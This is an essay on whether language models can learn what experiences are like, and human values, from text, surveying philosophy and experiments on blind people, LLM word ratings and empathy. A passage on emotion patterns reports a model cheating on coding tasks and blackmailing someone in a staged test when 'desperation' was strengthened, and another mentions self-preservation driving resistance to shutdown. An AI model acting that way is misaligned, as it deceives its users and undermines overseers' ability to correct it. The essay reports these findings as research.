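People dispute whether AI systems have experiences, so we cannot assume that a text-trained system has had none. Functionalist philosophers hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. Lewis thought of pain in this way, and many functionalists think a machine with the right organisation could feel, whatever it was made of. Chalmers argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were probably not conscious but that their successors might be. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may well depend on being alive, in which case better text prediction would bring a machine no closer to it.

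We can't tell whether a model has feelings from what it writes about them. It has trained on people's descriptions of their own feelings, so we should expect it to write fluently about pain whether or not it feels any.

The argument about values can survive this uncertainty in a weaker form. For silver, a model would need experiences that resemble the ones people write about, and would have to match them to the right descriptions. Even if predicting the next word of Luard's diary feels like something to a model, we have no particular reason to think that the feeling resembles exhaustion or grief. The model would also have no easy way to find out. A child learns the word "hurt" because adults say it when she falls over, but nobody can watch for the moment when a model is in pain and supply the word. Current models that process images have a closer link to what people see, but processing an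 image of a burn is still different from being burned.

### Knowing that pain is bad, and how bad

Testimony alone seems able to teach that pain is bad. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), explains what it may leave out. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat. A friend she has good reason to trust tells her it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her without thinking it through. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says she doesn't understand why. Understanding why, in Hills's sense, would require Eleanor to be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, draw the moral conclusion from the reasons for it, and do the same in similar cases.

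Models train on a great many explanations as well as verdicts, so they are not in Eleanor's position, as they would be if they had only the sentence "pain is bad" to go on. A model might explain why it is wrong to wake a dying patient for a blood test, and recognise that the case changes if the result could make her more comfortable. Those are abilities of the kind Hills describes, and they don't obviously require having been ill. The gap appears at the last step of the explanation, which is why the patient's pain is bad. Mørch's Mary could answer that it feels like this, meaning the pain in her burnt hand. A model can produce the same sentence, but unless it has felt something similar, it has nothing for "this" to refer to.

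Hills thinks understanding matters partly because we want people to act for the reasons that make an action right, not merely because a friend said it was right. Paulina Sliwa has replied that decent people often ask for moral advice and act on it, and that they do nothing wrong in doing so. For an AI system, reliability is probably the more pressing concern, because a learner that depends on testimony will be least reliable in situations nobody has described.

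Knowing how bad a pain is compared with other things takes more than knowing that it is bad. People can still learn much of this from others. Somebody who has had neither a kidney stone nor a broken leg can ask people who have had both which was worse. Weighing pain relief against other goods is harder. Suppose a drug would stop a dying woman's pain but leave her too drowsy to talk to her daughter. People who have faced this choice decide it differently, and few of them can report on both outcomes. A model could learn the range of their decisions and their reasons, perhaps better than any one nurse could. The nurse can also use her own memories to imagine the pain and the lost conversation together, which may help her when the patient's situation is unlike any she has met. It may also mislead her if the pain she remembers is unlike the patient's.

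Understanding pain is different from being moved by it, and first-hand experience doesn't guarantee that someone will be moved. Torturers presumably know very well what pain is like and rely on that knowledge. Experience doesn't seem necessary either. A developer could train a model to take trouble to avoid causing pain, and if the disposition held up, the model would have adopted the value without needing to have felt pain. Mørch argues that people in pain try to avoid it without needing any further desire, so feeling pain may give a person an especially direct motive. But that motive comes from the person's own pain. Kahane's Mary may learn from her burn why she shouldn't burn other people, but she could know this and still not care.

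### Machines with bodily needs

Some researchers think that machines will understand what matters only if something can go well or badly for them. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose building machines with something like homeostasis, the process by which living things keep their bodies within the limits that life requires, such as a range of temperature. They regard feelings as the mental expression of how well the body is doing, and suggest that such a machine might gain its own source of motivation and a new way to evaluate what it does. They propose to build it partly from soft materials. A soft robot fitted with sensors could register pressure or a tear in its skin as a change in its own condition, which it would then have to deal with. Man and Damasio write of "equivalents to feeling", which leaves some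 doubt about whether such a robot would feel.

Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, apply a related idea to other people's welfare in *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023). They say work on artificial empathy has focused on recognising emotions and performing the right responses, and has neglected affect, the feeling side of empathy. They warn that this encourages sociopathic behaviour, and argue that AI systems need an artificial form of vulnerability to be fully empathic. Their worry resembles the one about the swindler, who reads mourners well but feels nothing for them.

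It isn't clear how far such a robot would get beyond bronze. A thermostat also keeps a quantity within limits, and few people think it feels cold, so regulation alone doesn't show experience. If the robot did feel something, a low battery might resemble hunger and torn skin might resemble a wound, so it could have silver knowledge of hunger and injury. Shame, homesickness and the death of a child depend much more on a life spent among other people, which a robot could lack even if it had a body that needed looking after.

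Having stakes of its own would not be enough to make a robot care about anyone else's. Cruel people have vulnerable bodies too, and a hungry man who knows that hunger is bad may share his bread or steal somebody else's. To make a robot kind, its designers would also have to connect other people's states to its motives, so that a stranger's injury affected its choices in something like the way its own did. Much of the robot's moral behaviour would depend on that connection. Designers might try to build the same connection into a machine without bodily needs, and it is an open question whether vulnerability would make the connection stronger or more reliable.

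Vulnerability also has drawbacks. Man and Damasio want their machines to have self-preservation as an overarching goal, but alignment researchers often list it among the motives they least want an AI system to have, because it gives the system a reason to resist being switched off. If the design produced real feelings, the machines could also suffer. On the other hand, a robot with feelings could use memoirs as Cath's ambulance officer does, to learn which of its own states resemble the ones people describe. Today's text-trained systems have been given memoirs, but nobody has shown that they have experiences to compare with them.

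## People and models that learn about sensation from language

Mary is imaginary, but people who have been blind since birth learn about colour almost entirely through language. What they know about it gives some idea of how much sensory information language carries. They have advantages over a text-trained model, such as a body, other senses and the chance to ask questions, but a model trains on far more words than anyone hears in a lifetime.

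### What blind people know about colour

Research suggests that blind people can understand colour words better than John Locke expected. He thought a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow while believing that "yellow" was the name of their texture. Kelli, a blind four-year-old, knew that colours belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. Blind adults know that orange is similar to red and unlike blue. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many of them also share sighted people's associations between colours and adjectives, such as red with hot and blue with cold.

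People born blind know less about the colours of particular things. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 congenitally blind adults and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then skin texture, then colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated what share of each group had put the two in the same pile, and correlated the groups' results. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants put polar bears with sheep and swans because all three are white, but the blind participants' piles showed no such groups.

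This is surprising because colour was the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted participants mostly used the same one or two words for each colour pile, but their descriptions of shapes were long and varied. If blind people learned what animals look like by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not what colour it is. The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich was the odd one out in shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

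Another possibility is that sighted people rarely mention colours that everyone can see. In a reply to the animal study, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed collections of text and argued that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn typical animal colours. Smaller language models sometimes give green as the colour of a banana, apparently because people name a thing's colour more often when it is unusual. Larger models usually get such facts right. The same problem could affect learning about values, since a nurse may be more likely to write about the one night she left a dying patient alone than about all the nights she stayed.

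Blind people do much better when there is a reason for an object's colour. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted people how the colours of objects vary, as well as what they are. Both groups agreed that two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. The National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021) describes how people who have never seen a banana's colour still understand that any two bananas are likely to match, and why.

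A later experiment gave blind people, sighted people and a language model the same task. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs, each with one object that had a reason to be colourful and one that didn't, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. On average, a blind participant's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants. Blind people often explained their answers by what the maker wanted, such as using colour to grab a child's attention, while sighted people were more likely to mention books they owned.

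The model was a version of GPT-4 trained only on text, and its answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both the blind and sighted participants. The differences within pairs are more informative because the two objects in each pair have the same shape. GPT-4's differences correlated with those of the blind participants (0.60) but not clearly with those of the sighted participants (0.23), although the two groups' differences correlated with each other (0.51). These figures are uncertain because there were only 30 pairs, but they suggest that GPT-4 and blind people learn about colourfulness from language in partly different ways.

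GPT-4 also explained its answers, and its explanation for the instruction manual began "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one. People often write that phrase when they describe manuals, and the model reproduced it. We should be as careful with a model's claims to have felt something as with its claims to have seen something.

### Passing as someone who sees colour

The sociologist Harry Collins and his colleagues at Cardiff University tested a related ability by adapting Alan Turing's imitation game. In their version, a judge types questions to two people in other rooms. One has a certain ability or experience, and the other only pretends to have it. The judge, who also has it, tries to identify the pretender from the typed answers.

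In one condition, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally. In another, people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison, pretended to have it. The judges couldn't reliably tell the colour-blind people from those with normal colour vision, but they usually caught the people who were faking perfect pitch. Collins had predicted this because colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour, whereas most people have hardly ever heard anyone with perfect pitch describe what it is like. People who saw colours normally did badly when they pretended to be colour-blind in front of colour-blind judges, because few of them had spent much time listening to colour-blind people.

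Collins calls the colour-blind players' skill interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice, gained by talking with its practitioners. The groups in these experiments were small, so the contrast between conditions matters more than the exact rates. That contrast suggests that what outsiders can say about an experience depends heavily on how much insiders have talked about it. A language model may be like the colour-blind players when it writes about common experiences such as toothache, and more like the people without perfect pitch when it writes about rare ones. If so, this supports Gwern's advice to write about unusual experiences. Colour-blind players can pass the test without having seen the colours, so a model that passed it wouldn't have shown that it knew what they are like.

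Colour-blind people also have much more experience of colour than Mary. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* explains that people with the common red-green form confuse certain pairs, such as red and brown or pink and grey, but do see colours. This remaining experience may have helped the players. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* describes a study that provides some evidence that text alone teaches less. The researchers asked colour-seeing adults, colour-blind adults and GPT to match colours to abstract concepts and to words without established colour associations. The two groups of people gave very similar answers. GPT's answers were consistent across attempts but quite different from theirs.

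### Asking models to rate words

To test models on more than a single sense, researchers can ask them for the same word ratings that psychologists have collected from people. These ratings cover thousands of words on many dimensions, such as how pleasant a thing is and how much people use their feet with it. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 words. They gave the models the same instructions as the human raters, ran each model four times, and averaged its ratings.

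GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's ratings of words matched people's more closely on emotion, salience and mental imagery than on the senses and bodily movement. The median correlation on the first group was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4, and on the second it was 0.35 and 0.57. For example, both models' ratings of valence, meaning whether a word stands for something good or bad, correlated above 0.90 with people's. Their ratings of how much people experience a thing through actions of the foot or leg correlated only 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

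Xu and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had gained from its training on images. They found that it improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions most closely tied to vision (a correlation of 0.77 across 18 dimensions). On how visual a thing is, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. But the two models differed in other ways that OpenAI hadn't disclosed, so training on images may not explain the whole improvement. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 also covered Google's models. Its title states that models without grounding recover "non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts". Grounding is the tie between a word's meaning and perception, feeling, action or social life.

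Valence is the dimension closest to values, so the high correlation there is encouraging. Even the older model had learned very accurately from text which things people generally regard as good and bad. But the ratings are averages for single words. A model may correctly predict that people rate "grave" as unpleasant without being able to explain why Luard would want to visit twelve graves. The models may also have trained on the published ratings, which would inflate their scores, though memorisation would not obviously explain why they did so much worse on the ratings for feet and legs.

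### Asking what comes to mind

A rating task specifies which aspect of a word the model should consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) examines which aspects a model mentions when none is specified. It uses property generation, a method in which psychologists give people a word and ask for the properties, situations or associations that come to mind. The words are abstract nouns such as "justice", which don't refer to anything people can see or touch. People explaining such words draw heavily on things they have sensed, felt or done with others.

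The main experiment tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 293 nouns. Each model gave four properties for each noun, and all but one went through the whole list ten times. The researchers then compared the models' answers with people's answers from an earlier German study.

The instructions include an example that shows how the coding works. For the word "sympathy", the four properties are "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun".

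- People can feel a hug, so "hug" is a sensorimotor property.
- "Friends" implies more than one person, so it is social.
- "Joy" is an internal state.
- "Sun" doesn't describe sympathy and is connected to it only by theme or symbol, so it is an association.

The researchers put both associations and other abstract words in a category called verbal association. "Sympathy" therefore scores 25% in each of four categories. (They left the word out of the test because it appeared in the instructions.) If a model produced 40 properties for "sympathy" over ten runs, of which 24 were verbal associations, 8 social, 6 sensorimotor and 2 internal, its scores would be 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%.

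Each noun gets four such percentages from people and four from each model. For each category, the researchers correlate each model's percentages with people's across all the nouns. This is stricter than comparing averages. Suppose people give sensorimotor properties in 50% of their answers for "adventure" and 10% for "theory", and a model does the reverse. People and the model both average 30%, but they disagree about both words.

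All 21 models gave more verbal associations than people and fewer internal states. Their totals for sensorimotor and social properties were closer to people's, but they often gave these properties for different words. Averaged over the four categories, the best model's correlation with people was 0.375, while Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that two panels of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models agreed with one another much more than with people, although they came from different companies.

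The researchers then had the same models rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions. For the emotion dimension, the model rated its agreement with the statement "I relate this word with human emotion" on a scale from 1 to 7. The results were quite different. The table shows each model's average correlation with people on the two tasks.

| Model | Listing properties | Rating words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.707 |
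| Qwen3 8B | 0.373 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.717 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.277 | 0.760 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.264 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.719 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.270 | 0.297 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.196 | 0.706 |

Larger models generally did better at rating but not at listing. The clearest example is Google's Gemma 3, whose version with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did much better than the 4 billion version at rating but worse at listing. The best rating score was 0.76. The main text of *The Grounding Gap* puts the human ceiling at about 0.89, but two of its appendices put it at 0.78. If the lower figure is right, the best models rate these words about as well as a panel of people could.

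The rating results also make it less clear that training on images explains GPT-4's performance. Qwen3 8B, which trained on text, reached 0.807 on the sensory dimensions, while Qwen3-VL 8B, a version that also processes images, reached 0.300. Training on images is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good sensory ratings. Movement is still difficult, as it was for the models Xu and colleagues tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings of how much words relate to a person's own movement correlated only 0.119 with people's ratings.

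A second listing experiment used different nouns, categories and instructions. Participants had to give five clues that would let a partner guess the word. On 236 abstract words, the best model reached a correlation of about 0.36, against a human ceiling of 0.91. The models did better on 119 concrete words, such as ordinary objects, but their correlations of 0.29 to 0.53 were still far below what people achieve. These results support a weaker conclusion than the one Chlapanis and colleagues draw, that the problem is specific to abstract words.

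### Missing knowledge or different habits

The models rated abstract words too well to lack knowledge of how those words relate to feelings and the senses, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain their low listing scores. Rating is easier partly because the dimension is given and the model only has to supply a number, whereas in listing it has to choose four properties from thousands that would make sense. Similarly, people can recognise a name on a list that they couldn't have recalled.

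The researchers also examined two of the Gemma models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. They measured these features while the models responded to prompts that asked them to list properties without naming a dimension. For most of the dimensions, they found a feature whose activity correlated between 0.6 and 0.8 with people's ratings. In the smaller model, artificially strengthening a feature tied to internal states raised the share of such properties by 9.4%, and strengthening a social one raised the share of social properties by 14.7%. Information about the dimensions seems to be present when the models list properties, but to have little influence on which ones they give. However, some of the features also respond to words that have little to do with their category.

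*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people listed fewer perceptual features for animals than sighted people did, although the two groups shared a great deal of knowledge. Someone who learns about a sensation from language may therefore know plenty about it and still give it little weight. Similarly, a model may have learned a great deal about people's feelings but mention them less readily than people do.

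The models may also have been answering as assistants do. Fine-tuning rewards clear and informative answers, and for a word like "justice" an informative answer looks more like a definition than a memory. The Llama and Gemma models in the study had all been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Researchers could test this explanation by running the same models as they were after pretraining alone. If their lists were much more like people's, the assistant training would be the cause of the gap. Researchers could also ask a fine-tuned model to answer as a particular person, such as a nurse who has just finished a night shift. If that closed most of the gap, it would be hard to argue that the model can't draw on feelings when it produces words freely.

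The clue experiment gives some evidence against this explanation. Its instructions told both people and models to be informative, so both had a reason to write something like a definition, yet they gave quite different kinds of clue. Chlapanis and colleagues argue instead that a system which learns by predicting words from other words will naturally rely on verbal associations, and that more text or larger models probably won't change this. Their evidence on size is good, but they compared finished models without varying the training, so they can't say which stage of training produced this reliance.

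Some of the gap may come from the method. The people in the main experiment responded to German words and the models to English translations, which can have different associations. Translation can't be the whole explanation, because the clue experiment was in English and found a similar gap. Ten runs of one model are also not much like a panel of people with different experiences. A panel might include a judge's child and someone who has been to prison, and both would affect the average for "justice", while a model may give nearly the same four words each time. More runs would reduce random error but wouldn't add different experiences, and running one small model a hundred times instead of ten raised its score by only about 0.01.

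A smaller concern is that a language model sorted the properties into categories. In the main experiment, it agreed with a human expert 67.2% of the time, while two human coders in the German study agreed 76.8% of the time. But when people recoded the answers of three leading models by hand, the average correlation changed by only about 0.014.

The gap matters for learning values under all of these explanations. Suppose a hospital asks a model to draw up a visiting timetable. The model will probably answer well if someone asks whether a dying patient would be frightened to be alone at night, but if nobody asks, that fear may not affect the timetable. The listing results make this a reasonable concern, but they come from lists of words, so a study of decisions would be needed to confirm it. They aren't evidence about whether a model knows what the patient's fear is like, since a model could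 list "joy" and "fear" as often as people do without having felt either.

### Emotion inside a model

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a particular emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed these stories and extracted a pattern for each emotion. The patterns also appeared in situations that called for an emotion without naming it. For example, the fear pattern grew stronger when a user described taking a more dangerous dose of a painkiller.

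The patterns affected what the model did. When the researchers strengthened the desperation pattern, the model became more likely to cheat on programming tasks and, in a staged scenario, to blackmail someone. Strengthening the calm pattern had the opposite effect. The researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" and say their results don't show whether the model feels anything.

We should expect a good predictor of text to have patterns that represent emotions, whether or not it has feelings. To continue a story about a frightened man, a model has to keep track of his fear, because it affects what he says and does next. A novelist writing a terrified character also keeps the terror in mind, and may be calm while doing so. The model's patterns came from stories about characters, so they may represent anyone's fear.

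The effect on behaviour makes the question harder for functionalists, because a pattern that arises in desperate situations and leads to desperate acts plays part of the causal role of desperation. But human desperation also affects sleep, appetite, attention and memory, often for weeks, and these experiments don't show effects that broad or lasting. On other theories, including those that tie consciousness to being alive, the patterns provide very little evidence about feeling.

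This research helps with the problem that nobody can teach a model which of its states to call "hurt". Researchers can now find the internal pattern that goes with the word and see when it appears. This would help to match a model's states to people's descriptions if the states involved any feeling, but the experiments can't establish that they do.

They are more informative about whether a model acts on what it has learned. The model presumably learned how desperate people behave from human writing, and that knowledge can influence its own actions as well as the stories it writes. This is a reason to think that first-person accounts could shape a model's dispositions, but those dispositions may not be good. Many memoirs describe people who lied or stole when they were desperate and who wouldn't, on reflection, endorse what they did.

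### Whether human-like concepts help a system learn values

A model whose concepts differ from people's might still learn their values in another way. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether human-like concepts make learning these values easier. They collected people's judgements of short descriptions of actions, covering ten aspects of value such as fairness and honesty. They also asked people and several language models to judge how similar the actions were. Simulated agents then chose actions one at a time and received a reward for each, based on how people had judged it.

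An agent that has tried only a few actions has to guess the value of the rest from their similarity to those it knows. A simple way to do this is to take a weighted average:

estimated value = Σ (similarity × known value) / Σ similarity

Suppose an agent knows that people give 9 out of 10 for holding a dying man's hand and 1 out of 10 for selling him a fake relic. It is now considering whether to sell him a fake cure. An agent with human-like concepts sees that this is a fraud, so it might give the new action a similarity of 0.1 to holding his hand and 0.9 to selling the relic. Its estimate is

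(0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 + 0.9) = 1.8

and it leaves the cure alone. Another agent pays most attention to the fact that all three actions involve a dying man. It gives both similarities as 0.5, arrives at an estimate of 5, and might well try selling the cure to find out.

In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, the agents whose similarity judgements were closer to people's learned faster, chose fewer bad actions while learning, and generalised better to actions they hadn't tried. Choosing fewer bad actions while learning matters most for safety, because a system that learns not to defraud dying people only after doing it once has already done harm.

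The agents worked with a fixed set of short descriptions and received a human judgement after every choice. A diary has no fixed set of descriptions and nobody has rated the actions in it, so the reader has to work out from the lilac and the jam tins what was good about taking flowers to the graves. Judging which actions are alike is also a different task from listing a noun's properties, so we can't use the low scores in *The Grounding Gap* to predict how badly a model would do in Wynn's experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, might be excellent at judging which actions are alike even though its lists for "justice" don't look much like a person's.

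A more direct test would measure both in the same models. Researchers could score each model on how closely the properties it lists unprompted match those people list, give every model the same few memoirs, and then ask it to predict how the writers would judge actions the memoirs don't mention. If the models with more human-like lists made better predictions, the gap between models' lists and people's would matter for knowing values. If they did no better, models could apparently learn values well enough from text without human-like associations. Either way, researchers would need a separate test of whether the models acted on what they had learned. The agents in Wynn's experiment chose good actions because those actions earned rewards. If selling relics had earned the rewards instead, human-like concepts would presumably have helped the agents learn to do that faster too.

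## How well a report predicts another person's experience

Unlike a text-trained model, most readers of Luard's diary can draw on experiences similar to hers. Psychologists have measured how well people who can draw on similar experiences predict or infer what someone else feels.

### A stranger's rating

In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, published in *Science* in 2009, Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Timothy Wilson asked 33 female students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student. According to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), some saw the man's photograph and a short profile with his age, height, home town and favourite film, song and food, while the others saw only how another woman had rated her own date with him on a scale from 1 to 100. National Geographic's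 *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that each woman received the other kind of information after making her prediction, so all of them had both kinds before their dates. After the date, each woman rated it on the same scale.

The women who had predicted from a stranger's rating had an average error, the gap between predicted and actual enjoyment, 49% smaller than that of the women who had used the profile. Yet three quarters of the women thought the profile would have been the better guide to the date they had just been on, and 84% thought so about a future date with someone else.

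In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story, expecting another student to use it to assign them a personality type. Type A was positive, B was neutral, and C was negative, with members who "sacrifice their beliefs because they seek contentment rather than challenge". Half the students predicted their feelings after reading full descriptions of the types, and half after learning only how one other student had felt about being a C. Everyone was then assigned type C. Predictions based on the single report had 63% less error than those based on the descriptions. Most of the 63 other students who were later told about the experiment expected the descriptions to work better.

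A woman who sees a rating of 80 learns how good the date was, but not whether the man is funny or whether she will feel nervous. The rating falls short even of Cath's bronze standard, because it includes no description of how the date felt. Yet women predicted their enjoyment more accurately from a rating than by imagining the date themselves, although they had silver knowledge of dates to draw on. Someone can therefore predict how much another person will enjoy an event without knowing what the event is like, so accurate predictions from a model would not show that it had this knowledge.

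The bare report also conveyed less about values than the description did. A student who hears that somebody felt terrible about being a C learns that it hurts. If she reads that C types give up their beliefs for contentment, she can also see that it hurts because many people care about standing by what they believe. A system that had only the ratings could predict the distress without learning which value explains it.

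The rating may have helped partly because the women learned about speed dates in general, and not just about the man they were going to meet. They generally enjoyed their dates more than they had predicted. Suppose a woman expects 50 after reading a profile, and the date turns out to be a 70. She would have learned from a stranger's rating of 75 that these dates were more pleasant than she expected, but she might have learned the same thing from a rating of a different man.

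### How far people resemble one another

A stranger's rating works only as well as people's reactions agree. Suppose enjoyment of some event varies from person to person around an average, with a standard deviation of σ, a measure of how far people typically fall from that average. If someone predicts her own enjoyment by taking the mean of n strangers' ratings, her typical error is

σ × √(1 + 1/n)

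If σ is 15 points, predicting her experience from one stranger's report gives an error of about 21 points, and averaging ten strangers' reports gives an error of about 16. Even with ten thousand reports, the error would still be about 15 points, because the rest comes from real differences between people. A model trained on thousands of accounts of an event can get close to this limit, but to do better it has to know something about the person it is advising.

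In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), Gilbert predicts that if two people chosen at random ranked every possible human experience from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99%. He attributes this agreement partly to the body, since people everywhere prefer warmth to cold and a full stomach to hunger. He allows that strangers are a poor guide to questions such as one's favourite number. A text-trained model is in much the same position as Gilbert's hypothetical alien, who would know a great deal about the whole human species if it knew everything one person liked and disliked.

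The 99% figure is a guess, and a ranking of all experiences would include a huge number of easy comparisons, such as a good meal against a broken leg. People disagree far more about choices where their values matter. Families weighing a dying woman's pain relief against her last talks with her daughter would probably rate each outcome very differently from one another, so a stranger's rating would be a weak guide to any one family's.

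In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert says that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is more useful than knowing anything about the experience itself. That is a broad conclusion to draw from speed dates and a personality test. *Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015), which Gilbert co-wrote, reports more cautiously that a stranger's reaction is sometimes a better guide than a description, and that a stranger is sometimes as good a guide as a friend.

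Neither of the 2009 experiments tested anything like a diary, which normally contains both a verdict and a description. Readers may not use such an account well, even though it includes the verdict. *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) found that other people's reported feelings improved forecasts, but had less influence on people who also had information about the event. The number of people behind a report didn't affect how far participants adjusted their forecasts. A long, vivid memoir might therefore lead readers to rely more on their own imagination and less on the writer's reported feelings, and one memoir might influence them as much as fifty would. A model wouldn't necessarily share these habits, since training penalises it for predictions that ignore useful evidence.

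### Words, voices and faces

Gilbert's participants predicted their own future feelings. Other psychologists study empathic accuracy, which is how closely an observer's guess at what someone thought or felt matches that person's own report. William Ickes and his colleagues developed the usual method around 1990. Researchers film a conversation, ask a participant to watch the recording and write down what they were thinking or feeling at particular moments, and then ask someone else to infer those thoughts and feelings.

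Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, used this method to find out how much of the information is in the words. They filmed students competing to persuade a partner which films of the past ten years were most influential. The students then watched themselves and noted each thought or feeling they distinctly remembered having. From these notes the researchers chose eight thoughts, such as "Stop going so fast", and eight feelings, such as "beaten", and cut a clip ending at each of those moments. The clips averaged about 28 seconds.

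Another 197 students from the same university tried to infer what the person in each clip had reported. Some watched the full video, while others heard only the sound, read a transcript, or watched with the sound off. Two coders scored each answer from 0 to 2. When the student in the clip had written "BORED!", an answer that mentioned boredom scored 2, "calm, just listening" scored 1, and an answer that the student was probably interested scored 0.

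The table gives the average scores. The first column covers the 72 participants who had to infer both thoughts and feelings. The second covers the 68 who had to infer only feelings, and counts only the eight clips about feelings.

| What participants had | All 16 clips (maximum 32) | Feelings only (maximum 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Full video | 9.06 | 5.20 |
| Sound only | 8.86 | 4.56 |
| Transcript | 6.12 | 3.38 |
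| Silent video | 4.15 | 2.94 |

Hall and Schmid Mast estimated the score for guessing by shuffling some participants' answers among the clips and scoring them again, which gave 1.89 points out of 32. People who read transcripts scored 4.23 points above this and those who watched the full video scored 7.17 above it, so the words alone gave readers about 59% of the viewers' advantage over guessing. Adding the sound of the voice closed nearly all of the remaining gap. Across the 16 clips, readers' and viewers' scores correlated at 0.90, so the two groups tended to find the same clips easy or hard. This suggests that even the viewers relied mostly on the words.

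Each group had only 11 to 24 people, and the difference between the transcript and the silent video was not statistically significant. But an earlier study by Gesn and Ickes (1999) supports the conclusion about words. As Hall and Schmid Mast describe it, people did about equally well with full video and with sound alone, and far worse when they saw the video with the speech filtered so they could hear its tone but not the words. Gesn and Ickes had no group that read a transcript, so their study didn't test how well people do with words alone.

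Even with full video, participants earned only 28% of the possible points, although they were about the same age as the people in the clips and went to the same university. The test is hard because participants have to identify what someone was thinking at a particular second. Still, the result gives us some reason to doubt that human readers of a diary understand its writer as well as they feel they do.

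*Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy* (Kraus, 2017), the largest of the three studies, reports five experiments with 1,772 people. Kraus concluded that people judge someone's emotions more accurately when they hear the person without seeing them. In the first experiment, 300 people watched, heard, or both watched and heard pairs of friends teasing each other. They estimated how strongly each friend had felt 23 emotions, on a scale from 0 to 8. The average error was 2.57 points with sound only, 2.71 with sound and picture, and 2.74 with picture only. In the second, 133 pairs of strangers talked about films and food, once with the lights on and once in complete darkness. They estimated each other's feelings on a scale from 0 to 7, with an average error of 1.15 points in the light and 1.05 in the dark. Kraus suggests that seeing faces divides people's attention, and that people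 are good at controlling their facial expressions to hide their feelings.

Hall and Schmid Mast's viewers scored slightly higher than their listeners, so seeing the face did not lower accuracy in their study. The conflict is smaller than Kraus's title suggests, because a difference of 0.14 of a point on a scale from 0 to 8 is very small. *Voice-only does not meaningfully improve detection of emotions* (2018), a comment that reanalysed the data from all five experiments, judged the advantage too small to matter in practice.

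The scoring method also affects which observer counts as more accurate. Suppose a woman reports 6 for amusement, 0 for anger and 1 for shame. One observer guesses 8, 2 and 3, and another guesses 5, 1 and 0. The second observer has the smaller average error (1 point against 2), but the first matches the pattern of her answers exactly, with a correlation of 1 against about 0.94. Kraus used the average error. When Kraus rescored three of the experiments by correlation in a supplement to the paper, people who only heard the voice did not differ significantly from those who also saw the face. Perhaps listening alone led people to use the scale more as the speakers did, without helping them tell one emotion from another.

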